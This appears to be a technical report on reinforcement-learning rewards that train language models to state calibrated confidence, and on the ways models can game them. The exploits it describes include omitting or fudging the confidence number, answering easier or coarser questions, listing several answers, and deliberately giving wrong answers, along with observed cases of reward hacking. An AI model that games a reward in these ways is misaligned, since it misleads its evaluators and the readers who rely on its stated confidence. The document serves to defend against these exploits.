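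Forecasting systems often use the −1 default. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 14-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with the negative Brier score as the reward. A forecast that the parser couldn't read earned −1. *FutureWorld* (2026), a training environment for forecasting, has the same rule. In their final evaluation, Turtel and colleagues gave a missing forecast a Brier score of 0.25, the same as a forecast of 50%. Their trained models averaged about 0.19 to 0.20, so a missing forecast scored only slightly worse than an average one. That penalty is reasonable for a test but would be a weak deterrent in training.

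Turtel and colleagues also describe a routine that scores the quality of the text, where any formatting error "zeroes the reward". If this applied to the total reward, a formatting error would earn zero, the best possible negative Brier score. If it only cancels a bonus for good explanations, it is harmless. Anyone who copies such a rule should check whether the code zeroes the total reward or only the bonus.

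### Confidence that can be read in more than one way

Suppose a response contains two confidence tags, one with 0.9 and one with 0.6. A parser that always takes the last tag reads 0.6, so the model gains nothing from the extra tag, but a reader cannot tell which number the reward used. The model gains only if the code scores both tags and keeps the better result. It can then write 0 and 1 every time and receive 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its average reward is p, the probability that the answer is right, just as if it had left the confidence out. The safest rule is to require exactly one tag and treat anything else as unreadable. In training, Tan and colleagues give a small reward for each tag that appears exactly once, though at evaluation they take the last valid one.

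Ranges create the same problem. If the parser scored "0 to 1" by whichever end is closer to the outcome, the response would again earn p. Using the midpoint prevents this, but then "0 to 1" and "0.4 to 0.6" both count as 0.5. A pattern that allows minus signs can also misread "0.6-0.8" as 0.6 and −0.8. Rejecting ranges avoids all three problems.

Confidence stated in words, such as "fairly sure", has to be converted to a number. A fixed table gives the model nothing to exploit, but it makes the scale coarser, and readers may not interpret "fairly sure" as the number in the table. Using a language model for the conversion is riskier if that model can see the reference answer. It might read "probably right, though it could well be wrong" as high confidence when the answer is right and low confidence when it is wrong, so training would favour ambiguous wording. The conversion should therefore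 happen before grading and without the reference answer, or the format should require a number.

The text "1" may mean 1% or 100%. Some parsers divide by 100 only when the number is above 1, so they read "1" as 100% and "2" as 2%. If a model means 1% and its answer is wrong, its Brier penalty is then 1 instead of 0.0001. If the parser instead chose whichever reading fitted the outcome, "1" would earn almost p on average, where p is the probability that the answer is correct. The remedy is to use one scale everywhere and reject numbers that don't fit it. Whole numbers from 0 to 100 work well, because "0.9" is then invalid and can't be read as 0.9%. Tan and colleagues prove that when only certain values are allowed, the best report is the nearest allowed value above or below p. With whole percentages, rounding raises the expected Brier score by at most 0.000025.

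The effect of values outside the range depends on the formula. Under RLCR the expected reward is 2pc − c², which falls as c rises above p, so writing 5 only lowers the expected reward. One of the formulas that Tan and colleagues tested gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. Without a range check, a right answer with c = 5 would receive 5 points instead of at most 1. The bonus that Leng and colleagues proposed is linear in c, so c = 10 would give 19 times the largest legitimate bonus. Clipping such values to 0 or 1 prevents the gain, but it also turns a "60" that was meant as 60% into full certainty, so rejecting them is cleaner.

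The log score also fails at some valid probabilities. A wrong answer with c = 1 scores minus infinity, and code that replaces infinite values with 0 turns the worst score into the best one, so the model would do best by always claiming certainty. When Turtel and colleagues trained with ordinary GRPO and no safeguards, 39.3% of forecasts fell in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. Tan and colleagues avoid the problem by converting a stated integer n to (n + 0.5)/101, so no log score falls below about −5.3.

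A subtler case is the text "nan", which Python converts to a special value meaning "not a number". Any less-than or greater-than comparison with this value is false. A check that rejects numbers below 0 or above 1 therefore accepts it, while a check that accepts only numbers from 0 to 1 rejects it.

### Format rewards and follow-up prompts

Most pipelines also reward the model for following the format. RLCR gives a format reward if all four of its tags appear in the required order, and Damani and colleagues gave it the same weight as the calibration reward. If a compliant response earns 1 point, a model that omits the confidence loses four times the most an honest model could gain by omitting it. But the format reward has to depend on the value as well as on the tags. Otherwise a model could write "fairly high" between two correct tags, collect the format reward, and might still avoid the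 squared-error penalty.

Stating the confidence before the answer changes the model's incentive to answer well. Under RLCR, once the model has stated a confidence c, a right answer gets 2c more reward than a wrong one, so after c = 0 the model has no incentive to answer correctly. If the Brier term has double weight, the difference is 4c − 1, so after any c below 0.25 a wrong answer gets more reward than a right one.

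Requiring an analysis also helps calibration somewhat. When Damani and colleagues told their trained model to skip the analysis, calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, while average response length fell from 249 tokens to 113 and accuracy hardly changed.

Tan and colleagues used a more detailed scheme for one of their models, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters. The model earned 1 point for a valid whole number from 0 to 100, 0.5 for following the whole format, 0.1 for each opening or closing tag that appeared exactly once, and 0.5 for an answer of at most 1,000 characters. Their other models wrote JSON, a common data format with named fields, and earned a single format reward. That reward was 0.1 or 0.5 for Qwen 3, depending on the dataset, and 5 for Gemma 4, which needed a large reward to reduce the risk of training collapse.

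A format reward of 0.1 would be too small by itself to stop the model from omitting its confidence. If unreadable confidence incurred no squared-error penalty, the model would earn more reward by omitting it for every p between about 0.11 and 0.89. The worst-value default prevents this in those runs, and the format reward mainly helps the model learn the format sooner.

A large format reward can keep a model from learning much of what it should about correctness until it has mastered the format. Training compares each response with its group's average, so a format reward that every response earns cancels out. But if one response in a group of eight breaks the format and loses 5 points, the other seven each gain 0.625 relative to the average, whether their answers are right or wrong.

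Format rules should be more lenient in evaluation than in training, so that formatting errors don't distort the measure of calibration. When the untrained model gave no valid confidence, Damani and colleagues appended a sentence beginning "Thinking time ended" and had the model complete it with a number from 0 to 100. They always used this sentence for the correctness-only control, while the RLCR model wrote its confidence from 0 to 1 after an analysis. This difference in prompting could explain part of RLCR's advantage, but at most a small part. When they gave the control the RLCR prompt, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

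Follow-up prompts can hide a format exploit, since a model that has learned to omit its confidence will state it when asked. Evaluators should report how many responses needed a follow-up.

Leaving out unreadable responses is worse. If the model in the 100-question example gave no confidence on the 50 questions where p is 0.5 or 0.2, its measured Brier score would improve from 0.152 to 0.09. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 commercial models on 200 multiple-choice questions, argues that exclusion would flatter the models that refuse most often on difficult questions. It instead gave each refused or unreadable reply a random answer from the four options and a confidence of 25%, which has an expected Brier score of 0.1875.

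Five of the 15 models scored worse than the 0.1875 assigned to a refusal, so they would have done better by refusing every question. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, would have cut its score of 0.367 by about half. Giving refusals this default score is sensible for a published test, but training with the Brier score alone would then reward an overconfident model for refusing. Under RLCR, the reward for a refusal would be 0.25 − 0.1875 = 0.0625, so even a perfectly calibrated model would gain by refusing a trick question on which it does worse than chance.

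### Format failures that only look like gaming

The clearest example of a format error that looks like a loss of ability comes from RLCR itself. In the mathematics experiments, fine-tuning the model on written analyses before RLCR lowered its accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%. Damani and colleagues read the fine-tuned model's responses and found that it often reached the right answer in its reasoning but then put a seemingly random number between the answer tags. Accuracy rose to 49.8% when they added an instruction to the prompt telling the model not to put arbitrary numbers there if the question had nothing to do with mathematics.

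The model gave wrong answers after correct reasoning because of a habit it learned in training, though such answers can look deliberate. It had trained only on mathematics problems with numerical answers, so it was rewarded for putting a number between the tags, and it kept doing so on questions for which it received no reward. One sentence recovered 6.0 of the 7.1 percentage points lost, so most of the drop was not lost knowledge. Damani and colleagues suggest more varied training data, or a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

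Turtel and colleagues saw a different failure after they removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Only 7.9% of forecasts were extreme, but some responses switched between English and Chinese or broke off into fragments. The reward depended only on the final number, so it did not penalize bad writing. The team then deducted reward for foreign-language passages, gibberish and missing explanations. In a larger run with these safeguards, the problem was less common, though some broken sentences remained.

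Refusals can also have causes unrelated to confidence. In the test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, most refusals came on questions about the exact wording of well-known books, and most of those were refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. In one of Tan and colleagues' runs, with Qwen 3 on difficult mathematics, many responses had invalid formats, which distorted both accuracy and calibration. Their rules gave an invalid confidence the worst possible value, so the model could not gain by giving one.

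Plotting the share of unreadable responses against difficulty can help separate these cases. If leaving out the confidence only avoids the squared error, it helps the model most where p is near 0.5, so a model that exploits this should do it mainly on questions of medium difficulty. Responses that run out of space should be most common on the hardest questions. The model's accuracy on each question under a correctness-only control gives a rough estimate of p.

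### A valid number can still be uninformative

Format rules cannot ensure that a stated confidence is informative, since a model that writes "0.85" after every answer passes every check above. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) examined the values a model states before, during and after training with a calibration reward. Training reduced calibration error but did not improve AUROC. The model mostly shifted its responses among a few values it used often, and because these were high, it had trouble giving low confidence on hard questions.

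The paper traces this to the values the model tended to state before training, since other values rarely appear in the samples. If the model writes "0.3" once in 1,000 responses, a group of 32 samples has about a 3% chance of containing it, and a group of eight has less than a 1% chance. A format reward doesn't help, because "0.3" and "0.9" are both valid and receive the same reward.

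## Answering an easier question than the one asked

A model that answers "In the early 2000s" when asked for a year has answered an easier question. Its stated confidence can be honest and correctly formatted, so format rules do not detect the substitution.

### Why no scoring rule prevents it

Suppose a model has a 0.4 chance of answering a question correctly as its author intended. Under RLCR, an honest attempt earns p² on average, where p is the chance of being marked correct, so it earns 0.16. The model has a 0.95 chance of being right under an easier reading of the same words. If the grader always accepts that reading, the model states 0.95 and earns about 0.90 on average. If the grader accepts it with probability a, then p is 0.95a, and the easier reading earns more than the honest attempt when a is above about 0.42.

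A different scoring rule would not change this threshold. Damani and colleagues proved that under RLCR the best attainable reward rises with p, which removes the incentive to give deliberately wrong answers. But anything that raises p then raises the reward, whether the model has learned more or has picked an easier question. Tan and colleagues exclude the problem by assuming that every question has a well-defined set of correct answers.

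A reward for correctness alone has the same 42% threshold, so scoring stated confidence does not create this exploit, but it does change how much the model gains from it. With a fully lenient grader, the model gains 0.55 by switching questions under the correctness-only reward and 0.74 under RLCR. RLCR increases the gain from switching if the two success probabilities add up to more than 1, and reduces it if they add up to less than 1.

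This exploit is hard to detect from the usual metrics. Deliberate wrong answers lower accuracy, but answering an easier question raises it here from 40% to 95% and improves the expected Brier score from 0.24 to 0.05. Comparing the model with a control trained only for correctness may not reveal the exploit either, because the control's training also rewarded answering the easier question.

The harder the question, the less often a grader has to accept an easier reading for the switch to raise the model's expected reward. Suppose the model has probability p of answering the original question correctly and 0.95 of answering the easier one correctly. Switching then helps if the grader accepts the easier reading more than p/0.95 of the time, which is 84% for p = 0.8 but only about 5% for p = 0.05. A grader that wrongly accepts one easy reading in ten is therefore strict enough for the first question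 but too lenient for the second. Evaluators should look for substitution on the hardest questions first.

### What an easier question looks like

The table gives one example of each form.

| Question | Answer the asker wanted | Easier answer | Grader that accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was the population of New York in 1900? (meaning the state) | 7.3 million | 3.4 million, the figure for the city | One that allows either sense |
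| When did the Suez Canal open? | 1869 | In the 19th century | One that checks only whether the answer is true |
| Who led the first expedition to reach the South Pole? | Roald Amundsen | Amundsen, Scott or Shackleton | One that looks for the reference anywhere in the answer |
| What caused the Wall Street crash of 1929? | Heavy speculation with borrowed money, among other causes | A sudden collapse in share prices | One that allows any true statement on the topic |
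| Write a short biography of Ada Lovelace. | Specific facts about her life and work | She was an important figure in the history of science | One that checks only the claims in the text |

Coarse answers are probably the hardest of these to rule out, because they are true. *InFact* (2025), a paper on making factual answers more informative, gives the example of Barack Obama's birthplace. "Kapiolani Medical Center", "Honolulu" and "United States" are all correct, and each is easier to get right than the one before it.

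A list of answers can earn much more than a single answer, even when no single answer is likely to be right. Suppose the model gives Amundsen a 0.4 chance of being right, Scott 0.3 and Shackleton 0.2. Its best single answer earns 0.16. If the grader accepts any list that contains the right name, p is 0.9 and the list earns 0.81. The reader sees a confidence of 0.9 but cannot tell which of the three names it supports.

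The crash answer restates the question's premise. "Crash" means a collapse in share prices, so the answer is almost certainly true but doesn't explain the crash.

In long texts, the model also controls how many claims it makes. If the reward is the share of claims that are true, or an average score over sentences, the model can raise it by leaving out doubtful claims or adding easy ones. Suppose a text has two sentences, each with a 0.6 chance of being true. With honest confidence, the expected average log score is −0.67. Adding eight sentences that are each 99% likely to be true raises the average to −0.18, even though the expected score on the original two is unchanged.

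### What has happened in training

None of the papers discussed here on training stated confidence reports a model that learned to answer an easier question than the one asked. This report therefore labels the exploit "argued only" for short answers. The lack of cases is weak evidence of safety, because some of the main experiments used graders that would have blocked the exploit. For example, Damani and colleagues graded HotpotQA answers by exact match, which would reject "in the 19th century" if the reference answer were "1869".

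The closest experiment with stated confidence is *LoVeC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which trained models to write a confidence from 0 to 10 after every sentence of a paragraph about a given topic. In the runs that used GRPO, a frozen copy of the original model compared each sentence with retrieved evidence and rated its truth from 0 to 10. The reward was based on the log score, with a small bonus for truth. The model could change its sentences as well as its confidence, so it could have raised its reward by writing safer sentences.

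Under the reward function printed in Zhang and colleagues' paper, a detailed sentence rated 6 for truth, with a matching confidence of 6, would earn about 28.0 points, while a bland sentence rated 10, with a confidence of 10, would earn about 33.1. They mention informativeness as a secondary aim of the reward, but the function contains no term for it.

There was no sign that the model had exploited this. After GRPO training, its paragraphs averaged 131 words, down from 134, and average factuality was 0.73, up from 0.72. The variety of sentences and vocabulary hardly changed, and a check of 100 responses per method found no repetition loops or fixed templates. These tests do not measure vagueness or relevance directly, but a general shift to vague claims should have raised factuality by more than 0.01, so a large shift is unlikely. However, training made only one pass through the data and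 updated less than 1% of the model's parameters, and heavier training might have had more effect.

A model also answered an easier question when the reward depended on truth but not on stated confidence. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write long factual answers. An automatic checker split each answer into claims and searched the web for evidence on each one. In an early experiment, the team asked a model "Who is Leon Wildes?" It answered that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer scored well on detail and on precision, which is the share of claims that are supported.

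Their later runs compared several rewards. The win rate in the table is how often GPT-4o judged the trained model's answer better than the original model's, so 50% means no change in overall quality.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
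| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, small weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, ten times that weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision and detail produced the most accurate answers, but the judge rated them lowest. Chen and colleagues read these answers and found that general statements, which were true but less relevant to the question, had inflated both scores. This failure is labelled "observed under a related reward". It could also happen if a model stated a confidence for each sentence. The model could state near-certainty in general facts about immigration law and earn close to the maximum reward for each one.

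The paper also warns that rewarding precision makes answers shorter and less detailed, but its results support this only in part. Before reinforcement learning, the team fine-tuned the model on whichever of ten sampled answers had the highest precision, which reduced the number of supported claims per answer from 23.5 to 17.5. With reinforcement learning on precision alone, however, the figure was 30.0. The reward formula may explain the difference. It divides the number of supported claims by the total number of claims plus one, so one true claim scores 0.50 and fifty score 0.98. The added one was meant to prevent division by zero, but it also rewards extra claims that are unlikely to be wrong.

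A third kind of evidence comes from rewards for internal certainty. These rewards depend on the probabilities a model assigns to each next token (a word or word fragment), so they need no reference answers. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems with this kind of reward. In one run, they computed certainty with a fixed copy of the original model. After about 100 updates, the model being trained began to append a second, already solved problem to its answer. Its responses became much longer, and its accuracy collapsed. The reward was an average over all tokens, so a long stretch of predictable text could outweigh the uncertain part. This did not happen when Zhao and colleagues computed certainty with the current version of the model instead.

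Updating the scorer may not be enough in general. *Two is better than one* (2026) also computed certainty with the current model, and when certainty was the only reward, its model collapsed into templates of about 100 tokens. The paper cites earlier work that found such templates can appear regardless of the input. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), training on certainty raised certainty for both right and wrong programs, which made it less useful for telling them apart.

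These results were also "observed under a related reward", and they apply only partly to rewards for stated confidence. If a grader compares one extracted answer with a reference, a model gains nothing by appending an extra problem. The risk is greater when a reward averages over the parts of a long text, as the log score in *LoVeC* does.

### Fixing the question and the grader

The easiest remedy is to write the intended reading and the required precision into the prompt, for example "In which year did the Suez Canal open?" or "What was the population of New York State in 1900?" A coarse or convenient answer then clearly fails to answer the question, but this helps only if the grader applies the same standard. Someone also has to rewrite the questions, and a model trained only on carefully worded questions gets no practice with the vague ones that people often ask.

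Requiring one answer per reply stops lists as long as the rule applies to the text inside the answer tags, because a single pair of tags can hold three names. Some graders limit lists indirectly by using F1, a measure of word overlap that penalizes both missing and extra words. If the reference is "Roald Amundsen", the answer "Roald Amundsen, Robert Scott" has an F1 of 0.67, but so does the correct answer "Amundsen". A threshold that rejects the list therefore also rejects the surname. Questions that call for several answers, such as which awards Obama has received, need a separate rule.

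Exact matching blocks coarse answers, lists and restated premises. A model can still answer an easier sense of the question if the reference answer uses that sense too. The main drawback of exact matching is that it rejects correct answers in different words. If a model is right 80% of the time and the matcher rejects a tenth of its right answers over wording, only 72% of its answers are marked correct. A model perfectly calibrated to those grades would have a stated confidence of 0.72, which understates the 80% chance that its answer is true. Exact matching is also of little use for answers longer than a few words.

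A grader that sees the question can check whether an answer is relevant as well as true. For several of their tests, Damani and colleagues used a language model as the grader and gave it the question, the reference answer and the extracted answer, but withheld the reasoning because it might bias the verdict. Chen and colleagues had a judge compare each response with the original model's response to the same question, and added 0.1 to the reward if the new response was better. This raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4% compared with rewarding precision alone, and lowered precision by only 1.6 percentage points.

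Adding relevance as a separate bonus lets a model trade it for something else. When Chen and colleagues gave more weight to detail, the win rate fell below 50% again. For a confidence reward, it is safer to mark an answer as correct only if it is both true and relevant. The stated confidence then covers both conditions, because p is the chance of meeting both. *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025) uses a similar idea in its "rubric gates", which build on written grading criteria. It also reports that a language model judge scores inconsistently when it considers all the criteria together, while scoring each one separately takes more computation and makes the result sensitive to how the criteria are weighted.

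A designer can discourage coarse answers without banning them by rewarding precision as well as truth. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (2024) proposes giving each question several reference answers, ordered from fine to coarse. An answer that matches any of them counts as accurate, but its credit for informativeness shrinks by a constant factor at each coarser level. With one possible setting, the credit is 1 for the finest answer, 0.37 for the next and 0.14 for the third.

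This credit could replace the correctness term in RLCR. It doesn't depend on c, so honest confidence would remain the best report. If "in the 19th century" earns a credit of 0.37 and has a 0.95 chance of being right, its expected reward is about 0.30. The model then has a higher expected reward for giving a year if its chance of getting the year right is above 0.55, and for giving the century otherwise. The designer sets this threshold by choosing the credit. Someone has to supply graded reference answers for every question. The figures here are arithmetic, not results from training.

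*Granuscore* (2026) measures how coarse a text is without a reference answer. It could be an easy way to check whether answers became coarser during training, but a designer who added it to the reward would have to watch for new ways of gaming it.

Rewards for long answers need to measure how much of the question each answer covers. Counting true claims is not enough, as the "detail" reward of Chen and colleagues showed. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) prepares a factual checklist for each question before training. The checklist can show which expected facts are missing, and claims about immigration law would earn nothing on a checklist about Leon Wildes. But the designer has to build a checklist for every question, and the model gets no credit for relevant facts that the checklist leaves out.

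All these graders can make mistakes, so people should regrade a sample of answers. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of $4 for a person to check one long response, so a sample of 200 would cost $800. If 5% of the answers avoid the question, the sample should contain about ten of them. Drawing more of the sample from hard questions would probably catch more, because models have the strongest incentive to avoid those.

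The instructions given to human regraders matter as much as the number of regraders. Zhang and colleagues had two people rate 312 sentences and found a correlation of 0.88 between their average ratings and those of GPT-4o, the automatic checker in the evaluation. But the people had the same fact-checking instructions as GPT-4o, so this agreement doesn't show whether the text answered the question. Regraders should see the original question and decide whether the answer gives the asker what they wanted. The evaluator can then recalculate accuracy and calibration from their verdicts. If a model states 0.95 confidence and the grader accepts 95% of its answers but people accept only 60%, its calibration error is 0.35, not zero.

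### When the question really is ambiguous

A model can fairly answer one reading of an ambiguous question. If someone asks for the population of New York in 1900 and nothing shows whether they mean the city or the state, the model has to choose. Answering "New York City had 3.4 million people" instead of just "3.4 million" shows which one it chose, so a reader who meant the state can ask again.

The stated confidence should also reflect doubt about what the asker meant. Suppose a question has two possible meanings, one of which asks for a figure about a city. If the model assigns a 0.6 probability to that meaning and a 0.95 probability that its figure for the city is correct, it should state a confidence of 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57. A grader that accepts a correct answer to either meaning would train the model to state 0.95 and leave out the doubt about meaning.

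Even a grader that always scores answers against the intended meaning can reward a model for answering the less likely one. Suppose there is a 0.7 probability that the asker meant the state and a 0.3 probability that they meant the city. If the model has a 0.4 chance of getting the state's population right and a 0.95 chance for the city's, the state answer has a success probability of 0.28 and the city answer has 0.285, so the city answer earns slightly more on average. This isn't gaming if the model names the city and states a confidence of 0.285, because the reader can see which question it answered and how doubtful the answer is.

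Coarse answers and lists can be legitimate. *Granuscore* notes that uncertain speakers often choose a coarser but still informative description. Historians date the oldest surviving photograph to 1826 or 1827, so "1826 or 1827" is a better answer than either year alone. But the record gives only one name for the polar explorer, so listing several only hides that the model does not know which one is correct.

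If an ambiguous question has more than one reasonable answer, the format can have the model state a separate confidence for each. Tan and colleagues point to a 1966 scheme by Shuford and colleagues that works this way, with an extra reward if the right answer is among those listed. In the New York example, the model would give one confidence for the city and another for the state, and the reader could see that it is much surer of the city.

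## Accuracy floors, separate training and permitted abstention

Giving wrong answers on purpose lowers a model's measured accuracy, unlike answering easier questions, so a designer can counter it by protecting accuracy directly. RLCR does this with its correctness term. A designer can also set a minimum accuracy, stop the confidence reward from influencing the answer, or let the model say "I don't know" and set the reward for that response in advance.

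### A minimum accuracy

An accuracy floor is a minimum accuracy that training must keep while it improves confidence. Suppose a designer uses the negative Brier score as the reward and requires an accuracy of at least F. The standard way to enforce such a constraint is to add a term with an adjustable weight λ, called a multiplier:

reward = λ × (outcome − F) − (c − outcome)².

After each batch, the training program raises λ if accuracy was below F and lowers it (but never below 0) if accuracy was above F. Because λ × F is the same for every response, it doesn't affect which response gets a higher reward, so the floor in effect adds only a correctness term with weight λ. At λ = 1, the reward is RLCR's reward minus a constant.

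Without that constant, an honest attempt earns λp − p(1 − p) on average and a deliberate wrong answer earns 0, so the attempt earns more only if p is above 1 − λ. At λ = 0.5, for example, the model does best by deliberately giving a wrong answer to every question with p below 0.5.

In the example of 100 questions, honest attempts produce 64 right answers on average, so a floor of 0.60 lets the model lose four of them. Abandoning a question improves the expected Brier score by p(1 − p) and loses an expected p right answers, so the gain per right answer lost is 1 − p. This is 0.8 for the hard questions, 0.5 for the middling ones and 0.1 for the easy ones. The model gains most by abandoning all 20 hard questions, which lowers its accuracy to exactly 0.60 and improves its Brier score from 0.152 to 0.120. The multiplier can settle anywhere between 0.5 and 0.8, because the constraint is then met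 and doesn't raise it further.

A floor of 0.64 would at first keep the model from abandoning the hard questions. But if training raised its success probability on the 50 easy questions from 0.9 to 0.98, the model would gain four right answers there and could abandon the hard questions without falling below the floor. The floor therefore has to rise as the model improves, and developers could set it using the accuracy of a control model trained for the same number of steps with a reward for correctness alone. The loss from abandoning the hard questions is also easy to miss in one pass through the 100 questions, because the standard error of accuracy is about 4 points, as large as the loss itself.

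### Separate floors for easy and hard questions

A designer can sort the questions into difficulty bands and give each band its own floor and multiplier. To protect every question in the example, the multipliers must be at least 0.1 for the easy band, 0.5 for the middle band and 0.8 for the hard band. The hard band matters most. When Tan and colleagues doubled the weight of the Brier term on a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, a small model lost, compared with the control rewarded only for correctness, over half its right answers on hard questions and about a sixth on easy ones.

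The bands have to stay fixed during training. If the program kept re-sorting questions by the current model's results, an abandoned question would move into a harder band with a lower floor. Questions can be sorted by the control's success rate on each one. Big-Math, a large set of mathematics problems, includes another model's success rate on each problem, and Damani and colleagues used those rates to choose their training data.

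A model can still lose accuracy on some questions in a band without changing the band's average much. If half the questions have p = 0.35 and half have p = 0.05, the average accuracy is 0.20, and it falls by only 0.025 if the model gives up on the harder half. Narrower bands reduce this problem but contain fewer questions, so their measured accuracy is noisier. At p = 0.2, a standard error of 2.5 percentage points requires about 250 responses.

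With the Brier score, fixing λ at 1 is simpler than setting floors and protects every question without bands. Floors are more useful with the log score, because the weight needed to make an attempt worthwhile grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no fixed weight protects every question. They also work as a check after training, where the designer rejects any model whose accuracy in some band is too low. Wu and colleagues use accuracy this way, as a goal to test rather than a constraint on training. None of the training methods described below enforces a floor, so both the case for floors and the ways around them are "argued only".

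### Paying for confidence only after right answers

Giving the confidence reward only for right answers removes the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose, but it makes the stated confidence useless. Without a penalty for confident wrong answers, the model does best by always claiming certainty. Suppose a right answer earns 1 − (1 − c)², where c is the stated confidence, and a wrong one earns 0. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is p × (1 − (1 − c)²), which is highest at c = 1 for any p above 0. At p = 0.2, an honest report earns 0.072 on average and a claim of certainty earns 0.2.

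A designer might instead give the confidence reward for a response only when most of the other responses to the same question are right. This also fails, but less obviously. Suppose two equally common kinds of question look the same to the model, but it has a 0.8 chance of success on one kind and 0.2 on the other. The honest report is 0.5. With eight responses per question, the first kind nearly always meets the condition and the second rarely does, so the report that earns the most reward is about 0.78. The model would also get little training in confidence on the questions it usually fails, where readers most need a warning. These problems too are "argued only".

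### Keeping the confidence reward away from the answer

In ordinary training, a response's reward affects the probability of every token in it, including those in the answer. With loss masking, a designer instead calculates two rewards, one for correctness, which applies to the reasoning and the answer, and one for confidence, which applies only to the text after the answer. A deliberate wrong answer with confidence 0 would still get an excellent confidence reward, but that reward would no longer make the wrong answer more likely. In staged training, the designer trains the model for correctness first and for confidence later.

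Damani and colleagues tried both together. They trained their finished correctness-only model further, using the Brier score as the only reward and applying it only to the uncertainty analysis and the confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, but fell to zero when they applied the same reward to the whole response. The table compares this model with their other methods on HotpotQA.

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score | Calibration error on other datasets |
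|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness first, then masked confidence training | 62.0% | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Correctness only, with a separate classifier for confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Reward for abstaining | 62.1% | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The masked model mostly learned the base rate of correct answers, so its confidence carried very little information despite a fairly low calibration error of 0.08. At 62.0% accuracy, a model that always stated 0.62 would have a Brier score of 0.24, the same as the masked model's.

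Something other than the mask may explain why the masked model did worse. Its training started from the correctness-only model, while RLCR started from the original model. Damani and colleagues suggest that correctness training may have left the model's responses too uniform for further learning, and that learning to answer and learning to judge answers may help each other. Running the masked training from the original model, with a correctness reward on the answer, would distinguish between these explanations.

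A separate classifier is the most complete form of separation, and it can't lower accuracy because the answering model doesn't change. However, it needs a second large model, and on unfamiliar datasets its confidence distinguished correct from incorrect answers less well than RLCR's, with an AUROC of 0.58 against 0.68. Wu and colleagues saw a similar pattern with the critic, a network that some reinforcement learning algorithms train to predict reward. They used its prediction at the end of a response as the confidence. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, the critic's calibration error was 0.061, compared with 0.177 for a model trained to state its confidence. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, the critic's error was higher than that model's, at 0.665 against 0.459.

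Masking has a loophole if the parser reads the last answer in a response. The model could write its real answer and then add a second answer, "unknown", in the uncertainty analysis, where the confidence reward applies. This loophole is "argued only", and rejecting any response with more than one answer closes it.

### Separation during a single training run

Ma and colleagues separated the two rewards within one training run. Their model writes its reasoning and answer, then a special marker, then its confidence. The program compares the correctness rewards within each group of eight responses and applies the result to the text before the marker. It compares the confidence rewards in the same way and applies that result to the text after the marker. The confidence reward is the absolute-error formula described earlier, which does not favour fully honest reports.

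This method averaged 60.8% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.128 over five mathematics tests. When the team removed only the separation, accuracy fell to 57.3% and calibration error roughly doubled to 0.258. This is the most direct evidence that separation helps. It also makes the mask a less likely explanation for the weak results of Damani and colleagues, although the two teams used different confidence rewards and different models.

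Training confidence separately does not fully protect accuracy, because the same parameters produce the answer and the confidence. In another test, Ma and colleagues trained the confidence on responses that did not come from the current model, and accuracy fell to 56.3%. Designers who train confidence in a later stage should therefore use responses from the current model and keep measuring accuracy.

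In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues applied separate training to a different kind of confidence. Their models chose from a list of options, and the confidence was the probability of the token that named the choice. This probability was above 0.99 in 95% to almost 100% of sampled responses, so reinforcement learning had almost no moderate values to reinforce. When the team replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning that led to a different choice, the model switched in at least 92% of cases and was again almost certain, so the final token apparently just copied the conclusion of the reasoning.

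They therefore trained that token separately and used ordinary correctness training for the rest of the response. The token's target was a probability of 1 for the chosen option if the choice was right, and an equal probability for every option if it was wrong. Across three model sizes and four datasets, calibration error was lower than with correctness-only training in all 12 comparisons. Accuracy was higher in eight and lower in four. The largest losses were on CommonsenseQA, at 2.7 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 1.4 points for the 8-billion-parameter one.

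These targets make the model somewhat overconfident. With two options and a success probability of p, the average target for the chosen option is p + (1 − p)/2, so a model that is right 80% of the time should learn to state 90% confidence. On a two-option content moderation task with about 89% accuracy, this alone would produce an error of 5 to 6 points, and Yaldiz and colleagues measured 7.1 to 8.7. A target of 0 for a wrong choice would remove the bias, but they wanted the chosen option to remain the most likely one so that the final choice always agreed with the reasoning.

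### Whether joint training costs accuracy

Ma and colleagues argue that separate training is necessary because improving accuracy and improving calibration have opposite effects on an overconfident model's confidence. Right answers tend to come with higher confidence than wrong ones, so making them more frequent raises average confidence, while better calibration requires lowering it.

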